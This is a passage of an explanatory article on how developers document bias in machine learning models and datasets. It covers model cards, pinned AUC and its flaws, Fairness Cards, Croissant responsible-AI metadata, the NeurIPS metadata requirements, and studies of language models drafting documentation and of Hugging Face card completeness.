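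For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues consider confidence intervals especially important when developers split results by several factors. Later researchers have built tools for the smallest groups. *meval* (2025) describes software that calculates some intervals differently when a group has 50 or fewer samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises an earlier approach for relying only on large-sample approximations and proposes a method for very sparse groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds each group's confidence interval into the fairness measure itself.

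A developer who checks 60 groups with 95% intervals should still expect about three of the intervals to miss the true rate by chance. Reporting only the ratio between the best and worst groups doesn't avoid the problem. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out that evaluators still have to measure every group, and many groups have too little data.

### The smile detector's card

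Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. One is for a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The detector is intended particularly for younger audiences, and its uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photographs. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because annotators labelled smiles by appearance, without knowing how the people felt.

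The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. The evaluation factors are only gender and age, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest. CelebA's annotators had sorted people by appearance into male or female and young or old. According to the card's caveats, other researchers had found unequal errors by skin type, two gender categories are not enough, and an ideal test set would also have labels for skin type, camera and lighting.

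The card charts all four error rates, which lie between about 4% and 14%, with 95% confidence intervals. The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results and measuring how much the rates vary.

Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, so a "smiling" label was more likely to be wrong if the face was an older man's. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector may not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

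That remedy may be right, but the false discovery rate alone doesn't establish the cause. The rate would also be high if few of the older men in the test set were smiling. A reader can compare it with the chart of false positive rates, but the card's text doesn't give the number of smiling and unsmiling faces in each group, which would make the cause much clearer. The test photographs also came from the same collection of celebrity photographs as the training set, so the results don't show how well the detector works on other people.

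### Two versions of a toxicity model

The other example card covers Perspective, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a comment is. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The card recommends using the model to help human moderators and give feedback to commenters, and warns against using it for fully automated moderation or judgements about individuals.

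The groups on this card are identity terms that appear in comments, such as "gay", not the people who write the comments. Jigsaw's researchers tested the model by putting different terms into the same template sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless. Real comments would have been harder to use because comments that mention certain groups are often attacks on them.

The card measures performance with the pinned AUC. An ordinary AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Researchers find the pinned AUC for "gay" by mixing comments that contain the word with an equal number from the whole test set and calculating the AUC of the mixture. If the model gives "I am a gay man" a higher score than a real insult about something else, the pinned AUC falls.

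Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw then changed the model's training to reduce this bias, and version 5 did better. The card charts the results for both versions. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for versions 1 and 6, between which the pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian".

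This is the closest either example comes to a history of bias work, since readers can compare the same measure before and after a mitigation. But the card doesn't describe the mitigation. Under ethical considerations, it lists Jigsaw's values and states that the model doesn't use a user's past comments, in order to protect privacy. Mitchell and colleagues mention the mitigation in the text of their paper and refer readers to the Perspective team's account for the techniques.

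Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw also exposed a flaw in the metric. When they deleted half of the harmless comments containing "gay" from the test set, the pinned AUC of version 1 rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model was the same. This apparent improvement was almost half as large as the one from Jigsaw's real changes. The comparison on the model card isn't affected, because its test set was balanced, but a developer who used the metric on real comments could easily have reported an improvement when the model hadn't improved.

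*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes three separate AUCs instead. The first uses only comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and is low when the model scores the harmless ones too high. The third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't, and is low when the model scores the toxic ones too low. Together they show which kind of mistake the model makes, which a single pinned AUC can hide.

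Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update the card with each new model release. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw published model cards for Perspective but retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an old version. Even an accurate card is useless to someone who can't tell which version of the model produced a score. The paper describes how other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking.

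Some of Perspective's biases lay outside the card's evaluation factors. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A test that swaps identity terms in English sentences would miss both problems. Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training comments, so outsiders could measure such differences but not explain them. They will no longer be able to measure them after 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

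### One model, opposite verdicts

Developers can count a smile detector's errors because each photograph has a right answer, but they can't do the same for a language model's story about a Muslim nurse. To measure bias in the stories, they have to choose the prompts and decide what counts as bias in the output and how to treat a refusal to answer.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested how much these choices matter. They used a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small open-weight language model), and varied everything else. Their prompts described a Christian man, a Muslim man, a Christian woman or a Muslim woman who worked, or wanted to work, as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher. Each prompt belonged to one of four families: a description of a job applicant, a story, an account of a workplace incident, or a human resources memo assessing a candidate.

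The study used five versions of each family's prompt and two settings for the randomness of the output, and ran each combination five times. That made 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 3,200 outputs, with 200 for each group in each family. A program searched the outputs for 12 words, including "submissive", "fanatical", "emotional" and "quiet". The simplest rule in the study flags the model if more than 5% of the outputs for any group contain any of the 12 words.

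| Outputs with a listed word (%) | Job applicant | Story | Incident | HR memo | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5 | 21.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Muslim men | 1.5 | 23.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| Christian women | 3.0 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Muslim women | 0.5 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Largest gap between groups (points) | 6.0 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

A tester who used only stories would flag the model for every group, and one who used only the memos would flag it for none, even if both described their methods honestly and calculated correctly.

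The caption to the study's main figure doesn't quite match these results. It puts every gap between groups at 5% at most, then gives the largest as six percentage points. In the appendix, two gaps exceed five points: 5.1 for the listed words and 6.0 for titles such as "Mr". The appendix also has errors. One passage gives Muslim women the highest rate for memos, at 6.5%, but the table shows 1.0% for them and the highest rate, 4.0%, for Muslim men. The table is more likely to be right, because its rows average to the overall figures and the highest rate in each family matches the filled-in card at the end of the paper.

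A bigger problem is that the figure compares gaps in one panel with rates in the other. The overall gaps look small, but every group's overall rate is above 5%, so the same rule would flag the model on the combined data too. The main finding still holds, because if evaluators applied a five-point limit to the gaps instead, they would flag the model on job applicants, stories and incidents, but not on memos.

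The memos' clean result is uncertain. The 4.0% for Muslim men is eight outputs out of 200, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the true rate could be above 5%. With the less random setting alone, the rate was 7%, which the rule would have flagged. The result for stories is much more certain, because even the lowest rate, 13.5%, is well above the limit. But stories were also longer than the other outputs, and "quiet" and "emotional" are ordinary words in fiction, so some of the difference probably comes from the type of writing. Vladimirova and colleagues attribute these patterns to what each prompt requests. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of prompts can determine whether the rule flags a result, though it is weak evidence about how prejudiced the model's writing is.

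They also ran a smaller test on a model from the French company Mistral, asking which of two people, Philippe or Elena, was a manager and which was an assistant. One set of prompts mentioned that Elena liked birdwatching and that Philippe disliked travelling. With the less random setting, the model chose Elena as manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With the more random setting, it chose Philippe in 28% and Elena in 26%. Vladimirova and colleagues call this a reversal, but Philippe led by only 14 answers to 13 out of 50, so it is safer to conclude that Elena's lead disappeared.

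### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers add a Fairness Card whenever they release a generative model or system, or publish a claim that they have made one fairer. It has eight mandatory fields:

1. The model, its version, and any differences between the model and the product built on it.
2. Its intended uses and the uses to avoid.
3. Which harms the evaluation covers, and from whose point of view.
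4. Which sensitive attributes and intersectional groups it covers.
5. The evaluation protocol, including prompts, wordings, randomness settings, number of outputs and treatment of refusals.
6. The metrics, scoring method and thresholds.
7. Mitigations, and what they cost in other respects.
8. How the developers will monitor fairness after release.

Much of this overlaps with a model card. The main addition is the evaluation protocol, which model cards cover only loosely because Mitchell and colleagues mostly had classifiers in mind. Refusals matter because evaluators often discard them as missing data. If a chatbot refuses more requests that mention one religion than another, evaluating only its remaining answers won't reveal the difference. In the Qwen experiment, refusals were too rare to affect the result.

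Vladimirova and colleagues concede that developers could still choose flattering prompts and document them perfectly. They also consider the objection that a standard form encourages box-ticking and makes a disputed measure look objective. They reply that the card standardises disclosure, not the meaning of fairness, so critics can see the choices and dispute them. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on critics having the time and money to repeat a test with other prompts. The paper also recommends reporting the worst result and how much results change with the wording, which guards against flattering prompts better than disclosure alone.

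They would consider a special form for fairness less urgent if large studies showed that conclusions stayed the same across different prompts and randomness settings, that refusals didn't systematically disadvantage some groups, and that reasonable scoring methods ranked models consistently.

Evidence on how much prompts affect results is mixed. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight language models on 200 statements about stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. In 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement, the answer changed at least once. Some of that was randomness, since answers changed in 6.3% of cases when the researchers asked the identical question three times, compared with 10.5% across three wordings. The ranking of the models barely changed under four of the five wordings. It changed more when the researchers turned the same statements into different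 kinds of task, with 9 of the 28 pairs of models switching order at least once.

Other findings have held when researchers reworded the prompts. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a test in which two commercial models rated 500 locations for qualities such as intelligence. One of them, Jev-1.14, gave lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality. When the researchers gave the model place names, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 however they worded the prompt.

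A small change of wording often matters less than Vladimirova and colleagues fear, but a change of task can matter a great deal, as it did with their stories and memos. That supports their case for disclosing the type of prompt. The tests could also be improved without collecting more answers. Gan and colleagues compared ways of collecting 200 answers per model. When all the answers came from a single prompt template, the bias score differed by an average of 10.6 percentage points from the score over all 360 templates. When the answers were spread at random over templates and statements, the difference was only 1.9 points.

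Vladimirova and colleagues filled in one Fairness Card for the Qwen experiment and another for an imaginary chatbot. The Qwen card lists the prompts, settings and search words in enough detail for someone to repeat the test, but gives no confidence intervals. Neither card has an entry for mitigations or for monitoring after release. Vladimirova and colleagues allow academic researchers to use a shorter form, but they consider both entries part of the minimum for a commercial product, which the chatbot card is meant to illustrate. They generated the Qwen card from a file in YAML, a text format with named fields that software can read.

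## Turning free text into machine-readable fields

A program can reliably compare thousands of datasets only if their creators put the same kind of information in the same named slot, called a structured field. Several groups have turned the questions on datasheets into such fields, and others have tried to fill them in with language models.

### One statement about bias in three formats

In their draft datasheet for the film reviews, Gebru and colleagues described the skew in the data in a paragraph. Someone who uploaded the reviews to Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing datasets and models, could make the same point in a dataset card:

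```
---
language:
- en
task_categories:
- text-classification
---
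## Considerations for Using the Data
### Discussion of Biases
All reviews are in English, about films and from one newsgroup.
```

The lines between the dashes are the metadata header, which is in YAML. Visitors to the site can filter datasets by the values in it. The header has no standard field for biases, so the statement goes in the free text below, under a heading from the platform's template. Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, does have a field for it:

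```
"rai:dataBiases": [
  "All reviews are in English, about films and from one newsgroup."
]
```

| Format | Where the statement goes | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A paragraph of free text | Whether the document exists and contains certain words |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Free text under a standard heading | Whether the header's values are valid, whether the heading is there, whether the text under it is still a placeholder |
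| Croissant | A named field | Whether the field exists and contains text |

In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) explain that they put the placeholder "More Information Needed" in every section of the Hugging Face template to encourage people to replace it. Many people who add a dataset to the platform didn't create it and can't answer every question, so the template lets others complete the card later.

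Header fields save a lot of reading when people fill them in. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) wanted to study only original models, so they used the headers of 231 model cards to exclude any model adapted from another, which left 176. They still had to take further steps against near-duplicates, partly because some developers hadn't named the model they started from.

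A program can confirm that a bias field contains text, but that doesn't make the text useful. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gives authors a validator that checks whether a Croissant file is valid JSON, follows the Croissant format, includes the required fields, and lets a program load records from the dataset in a reasonable time. The validator would accept both vague and specific descriptions of bias, but NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a separate tool for filling in the fields, warns authors against writing "the dataset may contain demographic bias". They should instead describe the actual distribution, for example that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, that a majority had higher education qualifications, and that this affected their judgements of quality.

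A valid field can also contain false information. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) includes a sample entry for ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages that researchers used to train the language model BLOOM. The entry's bias field describes safety ratings and the age, gender and ethnicity of the raters, but ROOTS has no such ratings. Somebody had copied the text word for word from the entry for DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 104 people had rated for safety, and the mistake was still there in September 2025. The ROOTS entry mentions a real skew towards "privileged voices and language varieties" under limitations, so a program that searched only the bias field would miss it.

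Dates are easier to check than prose, but they can also be wrong. The sample entry for The Stack, a collection of computer code, gives 31 December 2022 as the end of data collection, but its description puts the last downloads in June 2022. The entry's date fields also have names that aren't on the specification's list, so a program searching for the official names would miss the dates.

### How Croissant describes a dataset

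MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains the Croissant format. The format builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines (*Croissant*, 2024). A Croissant file is written in JSON-LD, a form of JSON in which a name such as "rai:dataBiases" refers to a published definition, so two organisations that use the name mean the same field.

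The format has four layers. For the film reviews, the first would contain general information such as the dataset's name, web address and licence. The second would list the resources, in this case the archive to download and the text files inside it. The third would describe the records, with one row per review and columns for the text and the label. The fourth would identify how machine learning uses each column, such as which one holds the label. A program can then download and load the reviews without special code.

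Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) report in *CroissantMiner* that over 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate most of it automatically by inspecting the files. Software can count columns this way, but it can't find out who labelled the data or why the creators chose one source over another.

That information belongs in the responsible AI (RAI) extension, which MLCommons published in March 2024. To design it, a working group compared existing forms, including data cards, nutrition labels and the templates on Hugging Face and Kaggle. The extension has 20 fields.

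| Subject | What creators record |
|---|---|
| Collection (5 fields) | Method, type of collection, raw sources, dates, missing data |
| Processing (3) | Cleaning, other changes, how they filled in missing values |
| Annotation (6) | Method, platform, labels per item, annotators' demographics, analysis of disagreements, labelling software |
| Content and effects (4) | Personal or sensitive information, biases, limitations, social impact |
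| Use and upkeep (2) | Intended uses, plan for releases and maintenance |

Nineteen of these fields take text, and the exception is the field for collection dates. Even the number of labels per item is text, so "3", "three" and "usually three" are all valid, and a program can't simply average them. The specification recommends values for the type of collection, such as "Surveys" and "Web Scraping", but creators don't have to use them. In its sample entry for a set of satellite images, that field contains the number of images.

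The annotation fields cover prejudice in the labels better than the datasheet does, because creators can record who the annotators were and whether annotators from different social groups systematically disagreed. In its discussion of inclusion, MLCommons mentions a field for the demographics of the people the data describe, but that field is missing from the list. The list also has no field for proxy features, error rates by group, or what the creators did about a bias they found. The bias field doesn't separate skewed data from prejudice in the labels, which a vocabulary of defined terms such as Doc-BiasO could do.

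Permissions have become more machine-readable than descriptions of bias. MLCommons (2026) announced in February that Croissant 1.1 can express a dataset's terms of use in standard vocabularies, including one with categories of permitted use. A program can compare these categories with a user's intended purpose, but it can still only display the text about biases for someone to read.

### NeurIPS makes the fields compulsory

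NeurIPS set up a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. In 2024 it encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar forms and to supply a Croissant file, but many authors found the early Croissant tools burdensome, according to Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*. They announced that the file would be compulsory for the 2025 conference because the main hosting platforms could now generate it.

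The track received 1,995 submissions in 2025. Most accepted papers had the required metadata, but NeurIPS reported that 11.9% of the files initially submitted lacked a licence, 4.9% lacked a description of the dataset and 3.5% lacked a web address. Use of the RAI extension, which was still optional, "remained minimal". The organisers blamed unclear instructions and the platforms' failure to export the RAI fields. Authors had mostly supplied the fields that a platform filled in for them or the conference required, which did not include the bias field.

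After the decisions, 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered an anonymous survey. Among the authors, 82% said hosting had gone smoothly, while 16% had run into difficulties, such as very large datasets or automatic generation that failed on complex ones. Most thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough (58%), and most rated the hosting and metadata rules effective or very effective at raising standards (63%). Among the reviewers, 69% found the automated metadata reports useful, but 11% had judged only the papers and hadn't looked at the datasets directly. The survey covers only people who chose to answer, and its questions were about the core file, so it doesn't show whether anybody learned more about bias.

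NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission would also need a minimal, eight-part set of RAI metadata.

| Field | What authors record |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in coverage, quality problems, uses to avoid |
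| Biases | Known or suspected bias in selection, labels or demographics, and how it may affect models |
| Personal or sensitive information | Which kinds the data contain, such as gender, age, health or political beliefs |
| Use cases | What the data should measure, the evidence that they do, and the uses that nobody has validated |
| Social impact | Benefits, risks of misuse, effects on particular communities, mitigations |
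| Synthetic data | Yes or no |
| Source datasets | Links to any datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance activities | How people or software collected, labelled and processed the data |

Authors who leave these fields out risk rejection. The rule covers only submissions that introduce new data (NeurIPS, 2026).

The 2026 set covers more than the original definitions did. MLCommons defines the bias field only as a description of biases "if applicable", whereas NeurIPS asks authors to say which groups may be over- or under-represented and how that could affect a model. The editing tool also includes an instruction to explain whether a structural imbalance was intentional, which is one of the few places in any of these forms where authors have to give a reason.

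The request for mitigations under social impact resembles the question that Gebru and colleagues dropped from the datasheet, but the tool's examples are mostly limits on what others may do with the data, such as a non-commercial licence or controlled access. An author could complete the field without mentioning any attempt to reduce a measured bias.

NeurIPS also lets authors use a field to point to a section of their paper if they can't express the information fully in Croissant, for example because it contains equations. This is sensible, but a program that collects bias statements from these files will sometimes find a reference to the paper instead of the statement itself.

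### What 602 papers contain

Much of the information for the RAI fields is already in the papers that introduce datasets. In October 2026 Arda and colleagues published a test of how well language models can extract it. They gathered 602 such papers, mostly on datasets that people often download from Hugging Face, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in 10 core Croissant fields and all 20 RAI fields for each paper.

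Twenty-two volunteers compared the model's answers with the text for 102 of the papers. At least three people rated each answer as correct, partially correct or not correct, and 83.4% of their 9,595 ratings were "correct". The volunteers replaced about 12% of the answers with their own. Nobody checked the answers for the other 500 papers.

The papers documented an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields. In the human-checked set, 11.9% of the core fields were empty, compared with 35.6% of the RAI fields. There were large differences within both groups, as this selection shows.

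| Field | Human-checked papers that document it (%) | Other papers that document it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name (core) | 100 | 100 |
| Licence (core) | 24 | 19 |
| Collection method | 100 | 99 |
| Collection dates | 26 | 21 |
| Annotators' demographics | 43 | 30 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30 | 26 |
| Biases | 74 | 49 |
| Limitations | 95 | 90 |
| Intended uses | 100 | 100 |

Licences are rare because authors tend to give them on the dataset's own page, and Arda and colleagues counted only what was in the paper. The figures for biases combine to about 53% of all 602 papers. The gap between 74% and 49% is hard to interpret. The 102 papers that Arda's team picked by hand may be better documented, but the model may also have missed statements in the others that a person would have found. Either figure could include vague statements, since any answer counts as documentation.

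Still, these papers discussed bias far more often than NeurIPS submissions in 2025 had completed RAI fields. The comparison is rough because the two sets of datasets differ, but it suggests that dataset creators often had something to say about bias and never copied it into the field.

The volunteers agreed well on simple questions and poorly on some others. Arda and colleagues measured this with Gwet's AC1, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.96 for whether the dataset receives regular updates. It was 0.93 for the method of filling in missing values, mainly because the papers clearly didn't describe one. It was only 0.45 for the analysis of annotators' disagreements and 0.46 for preprocessing. The lowest score, −0.09, was for the publisher, a seemingly simple field whose meaning wasn't settled. Some volunteers took it to mean the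 platform that hosts the dataset, others the conference, and others the authors' university.

Arda and colleagues then tested 24 extraction systems on 88 of the human-checked papers. They scored each field from 0 to 1, comparing short answers by rule and using another language model, GLM-5, to judge the long ones. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 overall, with 0.752 on the core fields and 0.687 on the RAI fields, and cost about 13 cents per paper. It scored 0.66 on the bias field. Systems that used the same model but divided the work into several steps scored lower, between 0.566 and 0.652, and left many more documented fields empty.

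These scores may be slightly generous. GLM-5 agreed with human judges on 71.5% of 200 answers chosen to include difficult cases, and was usually more lenient when it disagreed. Arda and colleagues conclude that even the best score isn't good enough for unattended use. They are particularly concerned about models that fill in the fields for biases, social impact and sensitive information when a paper doesn't cover them, because the record then attributes claims to authors who never made them.

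Arda and colleagues suspected that the benchmark favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it had drafted the answers that people checked. In a side experiment, they had volunteers check new drafts, written by GPT-5.4, for ten of the same papers. Against the answers based on these new drafts, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. A paper can support more than one reasonable summary of its biases, so the people checking the drafts weren't necessarily careless. But the choice of drafting model strongly influenced the final record, even after at least three people had reviewed every answer.

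### Programs that write the whole card

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models write complete cards. They matched 2,541 papers on generative AI models and datasets with the corresponding GitHub repositories and Hugging Face pages. Language models wrote reference cards from all three sources, and two experts rated a sample of 100 of these cards at about 4.1 out of 5 on average. Ten models then wrote the same cards from the papers alone.

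The best of the ten models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, filled in 79% of the fields in the reference model cards and 70% of those in the reference data cards. Three other language models rated the quality of its writing at 4.55 and 4.30 out of 5. Its text was mostly faithful to the papers, so its main fault was omission. Also giving it the repository and the Hugging Face page made almost no difference. Across all ten models, the cards covered over 70% of the reference content on explicit matters such as model details, but less than half on ethical considerations and maintenance.

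The winning Qwen model had an advantage because it had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the three judges. The weakness on ethics is more convincing than the win because it appeared in the average of all the models.

Toma and colleagues worked with fewer cards and looked at the errors more closely. They chose 48 long cards for popular models on Hugging Face and built two tools. The first, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It kept a median of 93.8% of the facts in the original. It also added or distorted something in 147 of 1,440 subsections, most often under intended users and ethical considerations, each of which had errors in 15 cards. In many cases it added intended users, such as businesses and educators, that the developers hadn't mentioned. In ten cards it copied the template's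 instructions into the ethics section.

The second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Toma and colleagues deleted the 48 original cards and gave MCGenie the remaining files in each repository, along with the research paper if there was one. A jury of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the new cards (54%) and one to three faulty subsections in each of the others. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were unsupported guesses, and the rest were citations that the jury couldn't verify. Some mismatches came from contradictory sources. For example, the paper for the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3 gives the number of audio channels as 80, but the configuration file gives it as 128.

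The 54% figure is shaky because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two main jurors, judged its own output, and Toma and colleagues did not check the jury's verdicts by hand. The cards were also much longer than usual and came from some of the best-known models on the platform, so a generator would probably have less information to work with for other models.

Neither tool could fill in results that nobody had measured. The section for intersectional groups was empty in 44 of the 48 original cards after MCTidy rearranged them, and in 41 of the 48 cards that MCGenie wrote. Without the research papers, MCGenie left the section empty every time. The section had one of the highest scores on an automatic similarity measure, because two empty sections closely resemble each other.

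### Should software write the record?

Like Gebru and colleagues, McMillan-Major and colleagues want documentation to make creators reflect on their work. They see a dataset as the result of subjective choices, and they used free text in the Hugging Face template so that creators would have to think about and explain those choices.

Supporters of automation argue that hand-written records can't keep up. Hugging Face hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, and Arda and colleagues report that people added over 32,000 a month in 2025. Zhang and colleagues say that many developers who share their work on such platforms lack the time or staff to document it thoroughly.

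The scale argument for automation is weaker than it looks for new datasets, because each one has a creator who could write its card. One of Google's teams needed 20 hours per card. At that rate, 32,000 datasets a month would take 640,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 4,000 people. That is too much for a central team, but each creator would spend only two and a half days on a card. Whether creators will do so depends on their motivation, which a conference can change by threatening to reject their papers. The case for automation is much stronger for the backlog of old datasets whose creators have moved on, and for datasets uploaded by someone other than the creator.

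The argument from reflection assumes that people write the record, but few authors filled in the RAI fields when they were optional at NeurIPS. A machine-written draft that a reader can check against its sources is more useful than "More Information Needed", at least for facts such as dates and sources.

All three teams recommend some human review of what the models write, although Toma and colleagues think very little is necessary. Stronger models have replaced the ones the teams tested, so error rates are probably lower now, but invented reasons may also be harder to notice when a model writes more fluently.

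Review also restores less reflection than it might seem to. In the experiment with GPT-5.4's drafts, the checkers had nothing at stake and were looking only for errors, yet the drafts strongly influenced what they approved. Creators rushing to meet a deadline would have even less reason to ask what a plausible paragraph about bias had left out. A simple safeguard would be to let software fill in the factual fields and require creators to write their own entries on biases, limitations and mitigations before they see a draft. None of the three teams tested this.

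## What completed cards contain

Hugging Face lets anyone download its cards in bulk, so most research on what developers write in cards uses those. The studies measure three easily confused things: whether a model or dataset has a card at all, whether a particular section contains text, and whether that text includes any usable information about bias.

### Whether there is a card

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large count from July 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports another count of the model cards, made three months later, and *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) reports a count of the dataset cards from March 2023. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight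 Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent figures, from January 2026, but they cover only the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Study | Date of data | Looked at | Had a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 models | 21,902 (39.6%), excluding empty cards |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 6,758 datasets | 1,925 (28.5%), excluding empty cards |
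| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 models | 32,111 (42.8%) |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | 7,433 (30.9%), excluding empty cards |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 popular models | 498 (99.6%) |

The early figures are less bad than they sound, because hardly anybody used most of the undocumented models and datasets. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads in Liang's data, and datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95.0% in Yang's.

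The share of datasets with cards also depends on what counts as a card. Yang and colleagues found card files for 14,011 datasets, but 6,578 of those files were empty. Counting the empty files would have put the share at 58.2%, almost twice the share of datasets whose cards had any content.

Among popular models, then, nearly everyone now publishes a card. What developers put in it is another matter.

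### Whether the sections have text in them

Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 model cards for keywords that marked each section.

| Section | All cards (%) | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Most developers described how they had trained the model. Only about one in six described how well it worked, and a similar share described its limitations. The cards were also short, with an average of 191 words, though those of the top 100 averaged 521.

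Of the 639 cards with an environmental impact section, 542 contained text that matched the template of an automatic model-building tool, which had written that section itself. Software can estimate carbon emissions from the length of the training run, but it can report error rates by group only if somebody has supplied test data with group labels.

Keyword searches can't show whether the text under a heading belongs there, so Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards and compared them with the sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. They found a heading for intended use in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of all cards had the heading with no text beneath it, so only about a fifth had any text on the subject. Ethical considerations appeared in one card (0.3%), and caveats and recommendations also appeared in one. The card for a model that writes tweets in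 the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, had neither section.

The gap between that 0.3% and Liang's 17.4% for limitations probably comes mostly from differences in headings. Developers on Hugging Face tend to discuss bias under "Limitations", which isn't one of Mitchell's nine sections, so searching for "Ethical Considerations" will miss much of that discussion.

Dataset cards follow the same pattern. The platform's template includes a section called "Considerations for Using the Data" on social impact, biases and other limitations. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read 321 dataset cards and found that only 9% of the entries in that section had any content, compared with 68% in the general description. 12% of the cards identified who had annotated the data, which readers need to know if they suspect prejudice in the labels.

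Popular datasets had fuller cards. Yang and colleagues found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets had text in all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. But even in the top 100, the considerations section made up only 2.1% of the text, which a count of filled sections would not show.

It isn't clear whether developers have become more willing to discuss risks. Liang's team found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling, but *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, using data to about the start of 2024, reports that the share with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% in three years. The two searches used different definitions, which may explain the disagreement. Among conference papers, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024)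 found no improvement in the documentation of datasets published between 2021 and 2023.

The lowest figure comes from *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025), which found that 2.2% of the 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in June 2024 had documentation of risks, while 15.9% had documentation of an evaluation. These percentages include models without cards. On the same basis, Liang's figure for limitations would be about 7.5%. The share may have fallen as the platform grew roughly ninefold, or Chakraborti's team may have used a stricter test.

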